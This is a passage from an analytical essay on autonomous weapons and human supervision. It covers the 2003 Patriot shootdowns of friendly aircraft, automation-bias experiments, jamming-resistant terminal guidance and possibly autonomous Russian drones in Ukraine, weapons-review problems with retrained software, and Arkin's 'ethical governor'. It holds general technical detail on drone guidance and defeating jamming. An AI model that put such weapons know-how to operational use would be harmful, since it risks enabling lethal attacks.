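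Hawley tells the last part differently. Radar interference had produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor was a new type, the PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near the target. The seeker detected the F/A-18 instead of a missile.

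These accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. In Central Command's version, people believed the software and ordered a launch, whereas in Hawley's an officer gave an order without realising that it would cause one. Hawley's version is probably the better guide to how the launch happened, because he later led the Army's study of how Patriot crews supervise the system and he explains how a launch could follow from a precaution. He also says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, but Central Command announced that nobody would face discipline. Both statements could be true if senior officers rejected the recommendation.

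The matching reports were weaker evidence than they seemed. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". Suppose that each battery reports a false missile on one flight in 1,000 (an invented figure). If two batteries err independently, both will be wrong about the same flight only once in a million flights. If the same interference affects both, they will be wrong together on nearly one flight in 1,000, so the second report adds almost no evidence that the missile is real.

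### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board's task force counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and judged that Patriot had certainly destroyed eight and probably the ninth. Crews did not fire at six others because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. UPI (2003) reported that the batteries had launched 24 interceptors by 9 April.

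Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18%. Ding also includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire, and gets three out of 12, or 25%. The record looks much better when measured against all coalition air traffic within range. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within range of up to 62 Patriot units, so Patriot shot down roughly one in every 20,000.

A high proportion of Patriot's shots were mistakes because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a tiny error rate makes a large share of shots wrong. For only one shot in 100 to hit a friendly aircraft, Patriot would have had to shoot down fewer than one friendly sortie in about 450,000. Testers would need well over a million flights without a mistaken shot to demonstrate such a rate.

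The same software would look far more accurate in a war with heavier missile attacks. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had still hit two friendly aircraft, those aircraft would have made up about 0.2% of its engagements. The task force similarly said that Patriot's "largely automatic" way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

The task force identified two other shortfalls. The encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems also failed to share and compare their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". The task force wanted better identification as well as safe corridors that would protect returning aircraft even if their transponders failed.

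### How crews came to trust the software

Hawley traces the problem to a decision in the 1970s to adapt Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard needed to act almost by itself, and in a nuclear war its owners would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Early studies found its software too "brittle" for ordinary air defence because it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, crews had instructions not to use automatic mode.

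In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for semi-automatic operation, so Patriot crews switched to automatic. The Army was very pleased with the results. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no losses. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this was dangerous. He says a specialist on the later investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

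Hawley had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right. But the British board also found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training neglected false alarms. The American task force likewise reported that operators learned to trust the software.

Hawley thinks the job itself is also to blame. A supervisor has to stay alert for hours while nothing happens, then work out the situation and intervene within a minute. An Army general described this to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People who rarely do a task by hand also get worse at it, so supervisors are out of practice when they need to correct the machine. Patriot's design made supervision harder, because automatic mode was nearly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

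Ding places the blame even earlier, on how the Army bought the software. Its contractors settled the design first and tested it with operators near the end, when changes were expensive. Testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. Testing rules like those in the Pentagon's later directive would therefore have been enough only if somebody had acted on the results. Ding's argument fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18, because the ghost tracks that led to the F/A-18 shootdown were harder to foresee.

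### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on a task much like a Patriot crew's. They recruited roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each participant had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile.

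After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described as extensively tested or as still being tested.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more careful.

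However, switching was a mistake only when the advice was wrong, and about half of it was right. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested. The curve is therefore better evidence of how much people rely on AI than of how often they rely on it wrongly.

A later study of future officers addresses part of this problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the same test in 2025, with 702 members of the original sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials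 in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that distrust is a bigger problem than trust. This figure is doubtful. They say they considered only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with an algorithm's advice. That makes about 520 trials, including those where the advice agreed with the first answer, and they analysed 516. The 45% therefore probably includes many people who kept their answer because it was already correct.

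The result on wrong advice is more reliable, though it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% right during practice against 52% for the civilians. The adjusted comparison accounts for that, but not for the three years between the surveys or for the cadets having volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit. The participants also had not sat at a screen for hours beforehand, and they did not risk dying if they hesitated.

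The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%), and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. That is sensible if the description is true. But the Army had taught Patriot crews that their system was reliable, so even people with good judgment about evidence would have trusted it too much. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* accordingly treats Patriot as a case of bias arising from an organisation's policies and procedures.

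Automation bias also explains less of the Tornado's loss than it might seem to. Participants in the experiments could check the advice by looking at the aircraft. The Patriot crew saw only a symbol, and its one other check, IFF, seemed to confirm what the symbol showed. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but it would have had little further information to check while it did.

### What changed afterwards

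After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Patriot batteries did not fire again during the invasion. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get such approval against a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

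The RAF's reviewing commander recommended a radio check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The US Army added oversight of firing decisions, changed the software and displays, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reports that in tests of later software, crews made the same kinds of mistake when events did not follow the script. The changes therefore seem to have helped more in situations like those of 2003 than in unfamiliar ones.

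The US Navy had a similar accident in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly F/A-18s and hit one. Investigators called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators also criticised a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its group, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

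### Better software or better supervision

One reading of the 2003 losses is that human supervision was nominal. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to act and almost no independent information, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 case may not have known he was giving an order to fire. An expert quoted by Breaking Defense called this kind of arrangement "the illusion of human judgment". If the person adds so little, designers could focus on the software instead. Narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado, and a seeker that could distinguish a fighter from a ballistic missile might have saved the F/A-18.

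Supporters of this view can also cite a case of people overruling a machine that was right. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified it as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. In Ding's account, which is less favourable to the machine, the system may have moved the airliner's track number to a navy jet that was landing. That would explain why crew members thought the airliner was descending towards them. People can also misidentify aircraft without such confusion. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, whose crews all survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that the suspected shooter was a fighter, not a missile battery.

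On the other reading, machines will keep making mistakes that their designers did not foresee, so designers have to make human control effective and armies have to train people to exercise it. The Defense Science Board took this view when it called for more operator control. Ghost tracks are good evidence for it, as is a Patriot failure in 1991. A timing error that built up during long operation let an Iraqi missile hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Better software can also make supervision worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

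Hawley provides the best support for the second reading, but he considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and says he no longer knows what adequate training for that would be. Ding thinks even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule Patriot's classifications. Hawley still accepts that defending against a mass missile attack requires nearly full autonomy, because operators checking each shot could not keep up.

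The facts of 2003 support the second reading, but they suggest that people have to exercise most of their control before the minute in which a crew decides. They could have narrowed the criteria for Iraq, kept the battery out of action until its communications equipment arrived, and routed returning aircraft away from the launchers. They could also have given Patriot a setting between its two modes, which would fire freely during a barrage but hold fire on a lone track until a distant sensor confirmed it. Waiting would sometimes let a real missile through, and an anti-radiation missile would be heading for the crew that waited.

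## Drones in Ukraine that keep their target when the radio link is jammed

Brecher and colleagues warned in 2016 that enemies would cut the communications that human control depends on, and both armies in Ukraine now do this every day. Both have responded with terminal guidance, software that steers a munition through the last part of its flight without an operator. In most attacks that use it, a person still chooses the target, though a few Russian drones appear to select targets autonomously.

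### How an operator loses a drone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, often carrying explosives, whose pilot steers by live video from its camera. A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies that carry the video and the pilot's commands, drowning out both. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She reports that Russia uses portable jammers to protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around something valuable, and larger equipment to disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's own jamming often interferes with its drones too.

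Pilots also lose drones without jamming. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and even a working link can lag by two or three seconds. A truck travelling at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards where the truck used to be.

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone towards the target area by hand, finds a vehicle in the video and locks on to it. The software then tracks the vehicle from one image to the next and steers the drone towards it, correcting for wind and the vehicle's movements. The attack continues even if the radio link fails, though the pilot may still be able to adjust the aim slightly while the link works.

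Bondar reports that the software can recognise and lock on to a target from about 1 km away in combat, up from 300 metres in earlier versions. The pilot can therefore lock on from outside a portable jammer's range. If the drone flies at 20 metres per second (a speed chosen for illustration), it crosses the last 300 metres in 15 seconds. Nobody can call it off during that time, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the target. The drone is still semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because a person has seen the particular vehicle and decided to attack it.

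Fibre-optic cable is another way to overcome jamming. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it that carries the video and commands, so radio noise has no effect and the pilot can steer or break off the attack until impact. In a later CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Bondar writes that the cable adds weight, leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight. She judges that terminal guidance resists jamming about as well without these drawbacks, though she cites no trial comparing the two. Over short distances, designers can therefore keep human control despite jamming if they accept a heavier drone with a smaller warhead.

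Operators can still control a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres, although a cable is impractical at that range. In 2025, operators of Ukraine's Lyutyi, a drone that has attacked Russian oil refineries, still flew most of the final approach by hand. One operator described a target more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials would not tell Bondar how the operators kept their connection. By June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). These drones can also find their position without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures.

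### Holding, recognising and choosing a target

News reports use "autonomous" for different abilities. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that jamming over Kyiv stops Russian Shahed attack drones guided by radio or satellite, but that autonomous ones still hit the city. That description would fit both a drone that finds its own way to coordinates a person entered and one that looks for something to attack. It is more useful to ask whether the software keeps tracking a target that a person chose, recognises a type of target, or searches for and chooses targets unaided.

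Both sides regularly use drones that can **hold a chosen target**. The operator marks a target, and the software follows whatever moves and stands out from the background, without distinguishing a tank from a bus. According to Trench Art, a newsletter that covers the war, Ukraine adopted this feature on a large scale for short-range FPV drones in 2025 and for longer-range winged drones in 2026. Russia's cheap Molniya drone has it as standard. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025. That figure includes any launches in which the software never took over, but it shows that the feature is on a mass-produced weapon.

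**Recognising a type of target** is routine in Ukraine, Bondar and Matt Mande report in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). The software compares the image with examples from its training and labels an object as a truck or an artillery piece, for example. One Ukrainian product has categories for infantry, armoured vehicles, civilian cars and minivans. A label can help a tired operator, who still decides whether to attack. The evidence for Russian drones is weaker. The maker of the Lancet, a more expensive attack drone, advertises better recognition and guidance, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one celebrated strike thought a person had flown the final approach.

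**Drones that find and choose targets unaided** were still experimental on both sides in August 2026, according to Meduza (2026), which summarised a New York Times investigation. Russia has repeatedly used such drones in combat. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine was running tests in Russian-occupied Crimea of software that selects targets independently. Nobody had reported any deaths from those tests.

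The Hornet, an American-developed drone that Ukraine uses in large numbers, is hard to classify. Janes (2026), a defence publisher, describes its software as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, says that Hornets home in on their targets semi-autonomously, and CEPA's *Ukraine’s Robot Warriors and a Behind-the-Lines Blitz* reports that they lock on to vehicles in the final phase of flight. None of these descriptions makes clear whether a person selects each vehicle. If an operator marks it on a screen, the drone is only following a target that a person chose. But if the drone flies along a road and attacks the first truck it recognises, it is an autonomous weapon system, and Ukraine may have been using thousands of them.

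### The Russian drones that may choose for themselves

The best evidence that drones choose targets without an operator concerns two Russian models, the V2U and a new version of the Molniya. Investigators infer what these drones do mainly from wreckage. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have communicated with them. Those recovered that October and November had no modem or other external link, but had a computer that could run recognition software. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

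A drone without a modem cannot be steered after launch, but it could be flying to fixed coordinates rather than choosing a target. To show that it chose one, investigators also need the software or a record of how the drone behaved. Bondar cites an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. She treats this as a group decision by the machines. But V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group.

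The evidence is better for an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. The investigators said the drone's code showed what kinds of target it was trained to recognise. They believe that an operator sent it to the petrol station and that it then selected an object there, such as a propane tank.

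The investigators work for one side in the war, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Reporters did see and photograph two similar drones. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar had already written of civilian casualties from V2U attacks, and if any of those people died, the experts may be wrong.

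Whether the drone was autonomous in the Pentagon's sense is also debatable. A person chose the petrol station. If the tanks at that station count as a specific target group, the Molniya was semi-autonomous, like the American bomb whose small munitions each select a vehicle from a convoy. It would be autonomous if it could also have attacked tanks elsewhere.

According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded before reaching its target. The deaths therefore seem to have resulted from a decision to attack the station and a failure of navigation, so this was not clearly a case of mistaken identity. In the V2U incident, the drones may have mistaken civilians for soldiers, or the software may never have distinguished between them.

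Confirmed misidentifications are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that they are rare. A drone that has lost its link sends back no video of what it hit, and the explosion usually destroys its computer. Unless another drone filmed the strike, the side that launched it may never learn that it hit the wrong vehicle. The opposing army has the wreckage, but it also has a reason to describe every civilian death as deliberate.

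### How much terminal guidance improves the odds

The best-known figures come from a 2025 study by Bondar, who reports that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raised the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Several people from different military organisations and companies told her these numbers were correct. She also reports that forces could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

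The drop in the number of drones needed per hit does not independently confirm the higher hit rate. If each drone has a 12% chance of hitting, an army needs an average of about eight (1 ÷ 0.12) to score one hit. At 75%, it needs 1.3. Whoever supplied the drone counts may have calculated them from the hit rates.

The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot. Bondar writes that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without terminal guidance. For them, a rate of 70–80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high, below the three- to fourfold improvement in her summary. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, reports a rise in accuracy from 30–50% to around 80%, close to Bondar's figures for skilled pilots.

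Neither set of figures includes a count of missions or a fixed definition of success. Bondar notes that drones with this software usually hit a tank somewhere, but not necessarily at a weak point, so a "successful" strike may leave the tank repairable. The success rate also depends on which drones people count. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough to lock on, and 45 hit. A manufacturer would prefer to quote the 75% success rate for the drones that locked on rather than the 45% for all those launched.

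Even an accurate count could mislead if the better units received the new drones first or saved them for clear days and easy targets. A fair test would assign drones with and without the software at random to similar missions and count every launch. An army at war might reasonably refuse to run such a test, but without one nobody can separate the effect of the software from that of the crews.

An unnamed defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. RSIS reports that analysts identified 130 strikes by drones of this range on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they cover different months and the 130 includes only attacks on vehicles that outsiders could identify.

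Terminal guidance probably still helps a lot. It removes the need for a radio link when jamming is strongest, and both armies have put it on weapons they buy in bulk. Only 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, about 0.5%, had AI features. The growth since then suggests that its forces found them worth having. The precise figures of 70% or 80% are much less certain.

### Who makes the decision to attack

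Ukrainian officials told Bondar in 2025 that they wanted as much autonomy as possible in finding, tracking and reaching targets, but that people would still decide whether to attack. They wanted autonomy because Russia has far more soldiers and because tired or frightened operators make mistakes. *Defining Autonomy* reports that a typical strike in 2026 still involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage.

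This limit comes more from command habit than from law. Bondar found that Ukraine had no official definition of an autonomous weapon system, so no rule marked the point at which better guidance software would turn a drone into one. Some developers intend to go past that point. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose terminal guidance is in mass production, told her it hoped pilots would eventually need only to launch a drone and give it a location on the map. It also wanted sentry drones that would take off on their own to intercept enemy drones attacking a trench.

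In October 2026 the company's communications director told the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) that it was no longer possible to stop the development of autonomous drones. He has an obvious commercial interest, but the tests in Crimea suggest that the government is at least keeping the option open. After the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, however, a Ukrainian commander quoted by Semafor called such weapons "a risk for the whole world". Valle (2026) writes in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

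Terminal guidance may also change who makes the decision. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, because they no longer need to fly well. They still need to tell an enemy truck from a civilian one in poor video, and half an hour is not long to learn that. An army that cuts only the flight training would avoid the mistake the US Army made with its Patriot crews after 1991, but an army short of people will be tempted to cut the rest of the training too.

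### Legal reviews when the software keeps changing

Drone makers often retrain recognition software because the enemy changes its camouflage and builds new decoys. This is a problem for armies that must review a weapon before using it. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) argue that testing a system based on machine learning can take longer than building its next version. If testing takes 60 days and the manufacturer releases an update every 14 days, four newer versions will exist by the time reviewers approve the original. That approval may be a poor guide to how the newer versions behave, since even a small change to the training data can alter the software's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace.

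Their argument covers testing, the Pentagon's senior review and the legal weapons review, which has been US policy since 1974. All three rely on much the same evidence, but the senior review is under the most time pressure.

Wood and Hamilton think that a review that begins only when a weapon is ready to field is too late to keep up with the technology. They add that if the review finds a fault, engineers have to correct every later version built on the faulty one. Ding made a similar complaint about Patriot.

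Cutting the review would save time, but they reject that for legal and military reasons. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review happens while engineers are still working on a design instead of at the end. Companies could choose whether to ask for advice, and the advisers could not block anything.

This proposal would probably catch some faults early. A lawyer could point out in the first month that a drone has no way to stop searching after a set time, and adding one then would be cheap. But the proposal does less for updates after fielding, when a manufacturer may want to send new software to the front within days and someone still has to test each version. A company in a hurry can also ignore its advisers or never consult them. And an adviser who helped shape a design should not be the one who later judges it.

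Retesting the software after an update is also easier if a person chooses the target, because testers mainly have to check that the drone stays on the object the operator marked. If the new version mistakes a bus for an army truck, an operator looking at the picture may notice. If the software chooses unaided, every update can change what the drone attacks, so testers have to recheck its choices across all the places where it might search. Requiring a person to choose the target therefore slows some attacks but allows faster updates.

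### What jamming does to the case for design limits

A rule that an operator must be able to intervene until the moment of impact would have barred both armies in Ukraine from using the terminal guidance they rely on. They would have been left with cables at short range and radio links that can be jammed at longer range. A rule requiring only that a person choose the target would have restricted them much less. The Pentagon's 2012 clause on lost communications took this milder approach.

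Even the milder rule has a drawback when the link fails before anyone has found a target. Refineries and bridges do not move, so a person can choose them before launch and the drone only has to find its way. But nobody knows where a truck 150 km behind the front will be when the drone arrives. Without a link, either the software chooses the target or the drone returns without attacking. This is the strongest case for the weapons that Brecher and colleagues wanted, and wider jamming would make the situation more common. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser on technology, expects jamming eventually to cover all of Russia and thinks Russia is ahead in AI-driven drones, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

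Nobody has published success rates for drones that choose their own targets, so it is unclear how much military advantage Russia gets from them. According to Bondar's account of Russian procurement, the state tends to pay for mass production only after a design has worked in combat, so state funding to mass-produce these drones would suggest that they work. Russia has been willing to keep experimenting after civilians were hurt, as the American advocates of autonomous weapons predicted.

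Such drones also have weaknesses. Ukraine could not jam the new Molniya, so it shot one down, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). Both armies use inflatable tanks and other decoys. Bondar's 2025 study says in one place that AI counters these decoys and in another that they confuse both recognition software and people. The second statement is more plausible because developers often have to retrain the software.

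The war also weakens an assumption behind design limits, that they are hard to remove. They are hard to remove from a warship's missile system, but the Molniya family of cheap drones includes both a version that holds a target chosen by an operator and one that picks its own. The V2U's modem was removed within a few months. On weapons like these, the next update may remove a limit written into the software. A fibre-optic drone with no targeting software is harder to make autonomous, because it cannot attack anything without its pilot.

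## Attempts to program the laws of war into the weapon

Some engineers treat the laws of war as a specification, like range or payload, that a weapon's software has to meet. Critics of design limits, by contrast, say that ethics holds weapons back, and most supporters want a person to make the ethical judgments. If the engineers are right, a weapon could choose its own targets and still have strict limits built in. *Taming the Killer Robot*, an article in an Air University journal, argues that people can state the conditions for using military AI ethically as clearly as those for similar civilian technology. It adds that banning autonomous weapons in advance would hinder the research needed to meet those conditions.

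### The 2008 report for the Navy

The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, paid for an early study of programming the laws of war into weapons. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wanted a machine that breaks those laws less often than soldiers do, which they thought was a low standard. They did not expect it to always do the right thing. They compared three ways to build it.

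In a top-down approach, engineers choose a set of rules and write software that applies them. People can read the rules, but they can conflict or produce terrible results in cases nobody foresaw. A robot told to prevent harm to humans, for example, might not know that a medic holding a knife over a wounded soldier is trying to help.

In a bottom-up approach, the robot learns from reward and correction, somewhat as a child does. It can adapt to new situations, but engineers still have to decide which behaviour to reward, and a neural network's choices come without explanations.

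Lin and colleagues preferred a hybrid of fixed rules and learning, which would give the robot a stable "character" suited to a soldier's job. They admitted that the technology was a long way off. Until then, they suggested programming the robot with the laws of war and each mission's rules of engagement as a substitute for morality, and sending it only into situations it could handle. This last condition limits use, so even their proposal did not rely on design alone.

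### How the ethical governor works

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, was already building a top-down version. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reports that the US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years, and that he found the project a hard sell. He called the main component an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that decides what the robot will do and the hardware that does it. The governor never proposes an attack itself. It works in six steps:

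1. The robot's control software proposes an action, such as bombing a group of soldiers.
2. The governor turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a hospital". A target counts as identified only if the sensors' certainty exceeds a threshold set before the mission.
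3. The governor compares these statements with every active prohibition. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in its memory permanently, while those from the rules of engagement can change with each mission. A single match blocks the attack.
4. It then looks for an obligation, meaning a mission rule that requires an attack on this kind of target. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
5. If the attack is still possible, the governor estimates the collateral damage from different weapons and release points. It looks for a combination that keeps the damage within the limit for a target of that importance.
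6. It lets the robot carry out that version of the attack. If no version is acceptable, the robot holds fire and reports which rule stopped it.

The fourth step is stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that it does not require. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, wanted every shot to be required by a rule, so that investigators could trace the shot to the people who wrote and accepted the rule.

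### A funeral and a convoy

In one of Arkin's scenarios, a simulated drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. He based it on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The control software proposes an attack, and the governor produces these statements:

| Statement | True? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a group of enemy fighters | Yes | It is a valid target |
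| The target is inside the kill zone | Yes | The mission allows an attack here |
| The target is near a cultural landmark | Yes | A prohibition applies |

The prohibition has the logical form "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark". Both parts are true, so the governor blocks the attack regardless of whether the mission requires it or how much damage it would do. If the fighters then walk to an empty road inside the kill zone, the second part becomes false and the governor then checks for an obligation.

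Translating the law into code changed it slightly. Arkin's team started from a legal rule that prohibits attacks on cultural property, but their code prohibits attacks on anyone near it. Under the law, a site can also lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. The stricter rule protects mourners in a cemetery, but an enemy who discovered it could meet there to avoid attack. Someone also has to decide how many metres count as "near".

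A second scenario tests the damage estimate. An enemy convoy is close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejects release points from which a bomb would damage either building and selects one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi. It allows this because the convoy's importance is 2 on a scale of 5, which permits "low" collateral damage, and the harm to the taxi falls within that limit.

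### How people can overrule it

An operator can stop an attack at once by pressing a button. Permitting an attack that the governor has forbidden takes two people, who must first read which rules they would be breaking. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. In the design that Arkin and colleagues published, an override simply reverses the governor's decision:

| Governor's decision | Override? | Result |
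|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Weapon cannot fire |

Taken literally, this logic is dangerous because the governor keeps re-evaluating the situation. Suppose an operator uses the override to stop an attack because a child has appeared, and a moment later the governor detects the child too and changes its decision to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the second row now applies and the weapon can fire. The two-person rule implies that the designers intended separate controls, but the published formula does not separate them. A safer design would have separate "stop" and "permit" signals, with "stop" always taking precedence.

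The three researchers also suggested leaving out the override that permits forbidden attacks, so that the system could err only by not firing. But it could still err by firing, because a governor that fails to detect a hospital will allow an attack on it even without an override.

### What the simulations showed

The governor ran in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions, with invented figures for each weapon. The simulated drone did not have to identify fighters from camera images. Arkin's team assumed that sensors would eventually do this accurately, even in the confusion of war. The demonstrations showed that the logic could block a forbidden attack and choose a less harmful release point when its information was correct. They involved no real battlefield sensors, no enemy trying to deceive the drone, and no comparison with soldiers' decisions.

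The team also built software that requires operators to read and accept each of a mission's obligations before launch and type their name to take responsibility. To test it, an experimenter posed as a new user and checked that the right rules appeared. The test did not show whether reading the rules makes operators behave better, which the team planned to study later.

Arkin and colleagues described their research as "proof of concept only". Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback", so he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use their work.

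### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical performance

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (January 2024) was a call for proposals on how to tell whether a weapon meets an ethical standard. The name refers to Isaac Asimov, whose science-fiction stories explored how simple laws for robots go wrong.

ASIMOV aims to produce numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it. It does not build weapons or their software. By December 2024, DARPA had awarded seven contracts, to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* puts CoVar's contract at $8 million, about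 27 times Arkin's Army grant.

The contractors are developing software that generates many variations of a scenario, from ethically easy to very hard, for testing simulated weapons. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

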